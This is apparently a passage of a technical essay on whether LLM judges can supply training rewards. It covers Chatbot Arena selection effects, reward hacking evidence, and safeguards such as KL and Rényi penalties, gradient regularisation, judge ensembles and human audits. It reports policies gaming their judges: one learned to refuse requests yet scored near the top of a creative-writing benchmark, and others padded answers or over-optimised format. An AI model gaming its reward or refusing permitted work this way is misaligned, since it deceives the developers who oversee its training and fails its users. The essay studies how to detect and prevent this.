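People trust judge-scored benchmarks largely because they agree with human votes. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024) reported a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard's rankings and Chatbot Arena's. Across ten models in *RSI Arena* (2026), the two benchmarks closest to the human ratings both used LLM judges to grade chat answers. But the length of a model's answers also correlated with its human rating, at 0.78, so judges and voters may agree partly because both favour long answers.

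Developers can optimise for votes as well. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million Chatbot Arena battles and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and the Arena's organisers had an interest in protecting their own reputation.

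Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that this gap is within the margin of error, but selecting the best score exploits this noise. With margins of about 20 points on each score, publishing the higher score of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average.

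The two sides disagree much more about the effect of testing many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena replies that the gain depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

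New votes remove an advantage due to noise, as LMArena says, but they don't remove a real difference in how much voters like two versions. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. LMArena thinks it is good if the Arena helps developers find their best models. That is reasonable if votes measure quality, but the highest-scoring of 27 versions is also more likely than the others to have features that voters overrate.

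Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70% lifted a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that an LLM judge scores Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain human votes. Still, it shows how much familiarity with a benchmark's kind of question can raise the scores a judge gives, though some of the gain may be real improvement on those questions.

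LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions of a model in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. This addresses noise in the scores, but not the selection of versions with features that voters overrate.

### What a credible evaluation needs

Evaluators should start with judges that the developer didn't use for rewards, training data or choosing between versions. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), for example, judges from other model families rescored the saved answers from two prompt-optimisation methods, and the same method stayed ahead. Its lead is therefore less likely to come from a quirk of one judge, but it could still come from preferences that the judges share, as it could in the prompt-writing experiment.

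The evaluation should therefore include tasks that have known answers and are as close as possible to the intended use. A program can check these answers without a judge's bias toward certain styles. Such tasks can't cover everything, since a policy's advice can get worse while its maths accuracy stays the same.

For the rest, people need to compare answers from before and after training without knowing which is which. It takes about 190 independent comparisons to detect, 80% of the time, a 60% preference for one version, and about 780 to detect a 55% preference. At a dollar or two per comparison, the larger sample costs less than $2,000.

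The same sample can show how far to trust the judge on the remaining answers. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating a judge separately for each model it grades, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to find errors that judges share. The sample should be random and include answers from the trained policy. The raters need enough time and information to notice mistakes.

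## Whether a judge with known flaws can still serve as a reward signal

A developer who accepts the evidence so far might decide that judges should never supply the reward. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Any judge cheap enough to score every answer in training overrates some poor answers.
2. Training that is strong enough to be useful leads the policy to those answers.
3. The score that the policy gains from them brings no quality.
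4. Developers can't detect this in time.

These premises give much better support to a weaker conclusion, that nobody should train on a judge's scores without an independent check. It follows if policies sometimes exploit their judges and the score doesn't reveal it. This happened with the policy that learned to refuse requests and still came close to the top of a creative-writing benchmark. The stronger conclusion, that nobody should train on a judge's scores at all, also requires that exploitation cancel out the policy's real improvements whatever precautions the developer takes. Whether it does depends on how well the precautions work.

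### Checking answers with rules

The simplest way to avoid a learned judge's errors is to train without one, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, using only rule-based rewards on maths, code and similar problems. In its 2025 report on R1, the company explained that policies may exploit a learned reward model in large-scale training, and that retraining the reward model takes extra computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek did use reward models to make R1's general answers more helpful, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

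*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows how much accuracy can be lost by using a judge when a program could check the answers. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on school maths problems, 37.5% of which it could already solve. Accuracy rose to 72.9% when a program checked the answers, but fell to 1.9% when an LLM judge of the same size graded them from 1 to 5, even though the judge received the correct answer to every problem. The best safeguard they tried raised the judge-trained policy's accuracy to 67.8%, still below what training with the program achieved without a safeguard.

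Rule-based rewards have flaws too. The program gave separate rewards for a correct answer and for the required format, and a smaller policy over-optimized for the format. Its final accuracy was 52.1%, compared with 56.2% when Ackermann and colleagues added a safeguard.

DeepSeek and the developers of Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Beam still train on judges' scores for open-ended answers, which no rule can grade. If they rejected every judge with known flaws, they would have to give up reinforcement learning on such tasks or pay people to grade every answer.

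### Combining several judges

One judge may overrate an answer that another scores correctly. In 2023, Coste and colleagues proposed training against several reward models at once, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Reward models trained on similar data tend to share errors, which a policy can still exploit.

The way a developer combines scores from several judges also affects which answers training favours. Suppose two judges each give an ordinary answer to the bread question 6 out of 10, but one gives a padded answer 10 and the other gives it 5. The padded answer averages 7.5, so training on the average favours it, even though one judge scored it below the ordinary answer. If the developer uses the lower of the two scores instead, the padded answer gets 5 and training favours the ordinary one. The developer could also drop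 the padded answer from the update because the judges disagree, so that training neither encourages nor discourages it.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested averaging and dropping with a 4-billion-parameter policy that learned from medical rubrics. They dropped an answer by replacing its reward with its group's mean, which made its advantage zero. In some runs they also weighted each judge by its confidence, using $1/(1 + \text{variance})$, where the variance comes from the probabilities the judge assigns to ratings from 1 to 5. A judge that puts all its probability on one rating has a weight of 1, while one split evenly between 2 and 4 has a weight of 0.5.

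| Training judges | Method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Single judge | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Single judge | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
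| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted, dropping disagreements | 0.364 |

Neither way of averaging the two judges beat the better judge alone, but both did once the researchers dropped cases where the judges disagreed. GPT-4o-mini both supplied rewards and graded the test, but a judge from another model family also ranked the best combination first.

The gain may be smaller than it looks. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, averaging Gemini and DeepSeek without dropping any answers scored 0.314. Dropping about 2% of answers lowered the score to 0.273, dropping 5% raised it to 0.330, and dropping 9% lowered it to 0.301. There is no obvious reason for dropping 2% to hurt so much when dropping 5% helps, so the differences probably arise because scores vary by a few hundredths between training runs. The reported intervals for HealthBench don't include this variation. The researchers also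 chose the 5% setting because it did best on these prompts, which are part of the test. On GPQA Diamond, where they trained five policies per method, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

Correcting a flaw directly may take fewer resources when the developer already knows what it is. Adding a length penalty to GPT-4o-mini's rewards cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the score on the 1,000 prompts from 0.296 to 0.314. Dropping cases where the two judges disagree can also discard useful warnings, because the policy learns nothing from an answer that only one judge correctly identifies as dangerous.

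### Limiting how far the policy moves

A policy that stays close to its starting point may never learn to write the answers its judge overrates. Developers can keep it close by adding a KL penalty or stopping training early. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the two methods had nearly the same effect. The reference judge's score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance. At any given distance, policies trained with a penalty got higher scores from the judge they were trained against, but no higher scores from the reference judge. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

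Later results on KL penalties are mixed. In their study of reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues tried penalties up to a strength of 0.1, and none stopped a policy from exploiting a judge that didn't reason. In the maths experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a tuned KL penalty raised the larger policy's final accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%, but the smaller policy's only from 20.7% to 24.2%.

The results conflict partly because the experiments measured different things. Liu and colleagues tested whether quality eventually fell, while the maths experiment measured accuracy at the end of training. A penalty can greatly improve a policy's final accuracy without preventing a decline from an earlier peak.

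A penalty's effect also depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose the scores that Liu and colleagues' judge gave to different answers to a prompt typically varied by about a point. Under their strongest penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, each extra point multiplies an answer's odds in the ideal policy by about 22,000. For an exploit that scores three points more than ordinary answers, the factor is about 10 trillion. The exploit would therefore come to make up most of the policy's answers even if the starting policy wrote it only once in a trillion answers, provided training ran long enough to find it. A much stronger penalty could prevent this, but it would also hold back real improvements worth a point or two.

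The tasks also differed. The maths judge had the correct answers, so a correct solution could probably score close to full marks, and an exploit could score little higher. An 8-billion-parameter policy writing essays may be unable to score 9 out of 9 without exploiting the judge, which leaves more room for an exploit to raise its score.

### Penalising steep gains in score

Ackermann and colleagues also tried to keep the policy away from regions where the judge is unreliable, however far it moves. Their method, gradient regularisation, subtracts a penalty for steepness from the average proxy score $J$:

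$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) - \gamma \, \| \nabla J(\pi) \|^2$$

The gradient $\nabla J$ measures how quickly the average score changes as the policy's weights change, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is based on the idea that exploits are often fragile. Two nearly identical answers can't differ much in quality, so if they get very different scores, at least one of the scores is probably wrong.

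This can be made precise. Suppose the true scores of two similar answers never differ by more than $\ell$, but the judge's scores differ by more than $K$ in a share $P$ of the pairs that a policy writes, with $K$ greater than $\ell$. The judge's average Bradley–Terry loss on those pairs then exceeds that of a perfect judge by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(\ell)\big)^2 P$$

With $K = 3$, $\ell = 1$ and $P = 0.1$, the excess is at least 0.01, which is small compared with a judge's loss of 0.69 from guessing. Steepness and error are therefore linked, but the link may be weak. The argument that flat regions contain fewer such pairs also assumes that answers vary continuously, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens. The support for the method is therefore mostly experimental.

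| Task and policy | Reward | Start | No safeguard | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 0.5B | LLM judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths, 1.5B | LLM judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Instructions, 1.5B | Reward model | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | Reward model | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The maths accuracies are stronger evidence than the instruction-following win rates because a program checked the maths answers. The win rates measure how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. The same model had labelled the reward models' training data, so a policy could raise its win rate by learning GPT-4.1-nano's biases. All the policies were small. The method adds little to training time because generating answers takes most of it. In one set-up, it lengthened each policy update from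 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

An earlier technique, the reference reset, seems to work partly for the same reason. The developer periodically replaces the frozen model in the KL penalty with a copy of the current policy. On a summarisation task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, according to a reference judge. In theory, several resets have the same ideal result as one weaker penalty, but no weaker penalty that Ackermann and colleagues tried did as well. They found that the gradient shrank late in each period between resets, and that the reward model's loss on the policy's answers fell with it. The path a policy takes during training may therefore matter, as well as how far it moves from its starting point.

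Gradient regularisation should do little against a consistent bias. If a judge adds a point to every confident answer, small changes in wording hardly affect the score, so the policy can get the extra point without a steep rise in reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favour flat regions where the judge is wrong, though they didn't see this happen.

### When rare errors are very large

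A KL penalty can fail completely if a judge's rare errors are large enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this for heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability that an error exceeds $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every $t > 0$.

For example, suppose the starting policy writes answers that the judge overrates by at least $x$ points with probability $1/x^2$. Raising that probability to $1/x$ adds about one point to the average score. This moves the policy by 0.14 nats when $x$ is 10, 0.036 when $x$ is 100 and 0.006 when $x$ is 1,000. The rarer and larger the errors it exploits, the less the policy has to move to gain that point. It can even gain ten or a hundred points this way with almost no penalty, without improving its answers.

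This doesn't happen when errors have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of quality. To test which case applies in practice, they used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 answers from a chat model of the same size. The scores looked roughly normal, which means light tails. They also searched directly for text with extreme scores and found nothing that would defeat the penalty. A policy that used the best result from that search 1% of the time would have moved by about 13 nats to gain about 0.02 points.

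These measurements suggest that the heavy-tailed failure is unlikely for Starling, but 16,000 answers are too few to show how the judge scores a one-in-a-million answer. Light tails also offer less protection than the theorem suggests, because it assumes that the judge's error is independent of the answer's quality. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption seems to be false in practice. Padding, for instance, raises the judge's error and lowers quality. LLM judges that mark on a fixed scale can't make unlimited errors, but a policy can still exploit them, as the one that learned to refuse requests did with a judge whose highest mark was 9.

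For judges that do make extreme errors, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of some order $a$ greater than 1:

$$D_a(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{a-1} \log \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{a}\right]$$

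This approaches the KL divergence as $a$ approaches 1. At order 2 it equals $\log(1 + \chi^2)$, so it is closely related to the χ² penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. In the example above, the order-2 divergence is 0.60 when $x$ is 10 and 0.69 when $x$ is 1,000, so larger errors no longer let the policy gain the point with a smaller divergence.

Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi divergence limits the gain in score when the chance of a score more than $t$ points from average falls like $e^{-t^\theta}$. The limit grows roughly as the divergence to the power $1/\theta$, so heavier tails (smaller $\theta$) allow more inflation. The theorem caps how misleading the proxy score can be for a developer, but it doesn't guarantee that quality improves.

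To test the idea, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on a reward model's scores raised to powers of up to 10. This keeps the answers in the same order but makes extreme scores far more extreme. With a KL penalty, the reference judge's score rose and then collapsed, but with Rényi penalties it mostly rose and levelled off. They saw a similar contrast when training a policy to attack an unmodified reward model.

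The first test shows what happens with heavy tails, but the researchers had to create those tails because common reward models seem to have light ones. The comparison also favours the Rényi penalties, because the researchers used the same coefficient for every order. The Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders were stronger penalties. A KL penalty with a larger coefficient might also have prevented some of the collapse.

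### What a limited run can gain

The premise that exploited score brings no quality is true by definition, but a developer cares about the total effect of training. If a policy gains one point of quality from better explanations and loses 0.3 points through padding, the run was worth doing.

Gao and colleagues found this pattern early in training, when quality rose before it fell. In the table above, the 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate rose from 26.3% to 44.2% with no safeguard except a well-chosen stopping point. But when Wang trained small policies on school maths with judges that didn't have the answers, accuracy never clearly improved, so even stopping at the best point would have achieved little. A limited run also has to beat alternatives that need less compute, such as imitating a stronger model's answers. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' experiments on refining rubrics, a run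 did so only with a refined rubric.

When quality does rise first, the developer doesn't need to stop at exactly the right moment. Let $u$ be the distance the policy has moved, measured by the square root of its KL divergence, divided by the distance at which quality peaks. Substituting this into Gao's formula for reinforcement learning gives the share of the peak gain that the policy keeps:

$$\frac{R(u)}{R_{\text{peak}}} = u\,(1 - \ln u)$$

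The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ cancel, so the result holds for any judge that follows the formula. A policy stopped at half the best KL divergence ($u \approx 0.71$) keeps 95% of the gain. At twice the best KL divergence ($u \approx 1.41$) it keeps 92%, and even at four times it keeps 61%.

The formula describes a gradual decline, so it may badly underestimate the damage when a policy suddenly discovers an exploit. A developer who kept training Liu and colleagues' policies past the point where they learned to refuse requests would have lost nearly everything. Stopping early also gives up any later improvement the policy could have made with a better judge.

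### Detecting exploitation

Almost every safeguard so far has a setting that was chosen by measuring quality: the strength of a penalty, the level of disagreement at which to drop an answer, or the step at which to stop. A developer who can't measure quality can't choose these settings well. The argument therefore depends heavily on its last premise, that developers can't detect exploitation in time.

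A developer who saves copies of the policy can discover an exploit after the training run has ended and go back to an earlier copy, losing only computing time. Requiring developers to find exploits during the run is therefore too strict. They need to find them before the policy reaches users or its answers enter another model's training data. OpenAI missed that deadline with the creature metaphors, which it found in GPT-5.5's training data after training had begun.

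An exposure audit before training can warn of known kinds of exploit, and the self-internalization gap can suggest when to stop. The size of the gradient may be another useful signal. In Ackermann and colleagues' maths runs without a safeguard, it rose as the policy began to exploit the judge. Monitoring it adds almost no overhead, but like gradient regularisation, it can miss a policy that exploits a consistent bias, because the gradient need not rise steeply.

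People can also look for exploits by reading the answers. If an exploit has reached 3% of answers, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Reading a sample would have caught the refusals, though it works less well for errors in fluent maths solutions.

Blind comparisons are better at detecting a gradual decline. A set of 190 comparisons is usually enough to detect a 60% preference, and running one set for each of ten saved copies against the starting policy would cost about $1,900 to $3,800 at the prices given earlier. The copy with the best result needs a fresh set of comparisons before release, because the highest of ten noisy results is biased upward.

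### Retraining the judge

Once a developer finds exploits, new labels can teach the judge to score them correctly. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reference judge chose the better of each pair. Wolf and colleagues used these choices to train a new 70-million-parameter reward model, then trained the policy against it.

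In the first round, the reference score dropped below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even beyond that distance. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. But a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, which was trained on just as many, so part of the benefit came from labelling the kinds of answer that the policy had started to write. Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds added little. Both averaging and taking the lowest score helped more when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

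The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Policies that restarted from the original model were the most reliable, while those that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier exploitation. Retraining the judge may therefore not repair a policy that has already learned an exploit, which is another reason to keep earlier copies of the policy.

The reference judge supplied the labels and measured the improvement, so the experiment shows that retraining brings a reward model closer to the source of its labels. If people supply the labels, the reward model will also learn their consistent errors. At a dollar or more per comparison, a round of this size would cost at least $1,000, and developers of larger models would probably need far more comparisons.

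Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that retraining a whole reward model every round takes too much computing power. They instead feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and update only a small part of the reward model during training. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points.

Their method is cheap partly because it uses no new labels. For each prompt, the reward model learns to prefer the answer it scored highest to the one it scored lowest. If the highest-scoring answer exploits a flaw in the reward model, this update reinforces the flaw. The method may help a reward model keep up with a changing policy, but it can't replace judgements from outside the model.

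### Where the argument holds

The strong conclusion is right for problems that a program can check, because a judge adds errors and brings no clear benefit. It is also right when a developer has no independent way to measure quality, because nobody could then tune a penalty, pick a stopping point or correct the judge. For most open-ended tasks, people with enough time and information can judge a sample of answers reasonably well, and the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion. The table compares the safeguards when a developer uses each one alone.

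| Safeguard | Premise it targets | Evidence | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | Judges overrate poor answers | 72.9% accuracy in school maths without a safeguard, against 67.8% for the best run with a judge | Low | Most open-ended answers have no rule |
| Several judges, dropping disagreements | Judges overrate poor answers | 0.364 on HealthBench, against 0.339 for the best single judge; no clear gain on GPQA Diamond | At least one more judgement per answer | Errors that the judges share |
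| KL penalty | Training leads to those answers | A large gain for one maths policy, but no protection in long open-ended runs | Little computation, but tuning needs quality measurements | Exploits that score far above honest answers |
| Gradient regularisation | Training leads to those answers | Better than a KL penalty for policies of up to 3 billion parameters | About 1% more time per step in one set-up | Consistent biases |
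| Rényi penalty | Training leads to those answers | The reference score levelled off instead of collapsing when errors were extreme | Tuning needs quality measurements | Unclear benefit for judges with light-tailed errors |
| Stopping early | Exploited score brings no quality | Quality often rises before it falls | Gives up possible later gains | Judges that never produce the early rise; sudden exploits |
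| Exposure audit | Developers can't detect exploitation in time | Predicted the first exploit in all 12 main runs that had one | Thousands of sampled answers before training | Patterns that nobody thought to test |
| Human checks of saved copies | Developers can't detect exploitation in time | Reading about a hundred answers exposed the refusals | About $1,900 to $3,800 for ten copies | Errors that raters don't notice |
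| Retraining the judge on new answers | Developers can't detect exploitation in time | Less over-optimisation in each round, with small gains after the third | New labels and a new training run each round | Errors in the labels |
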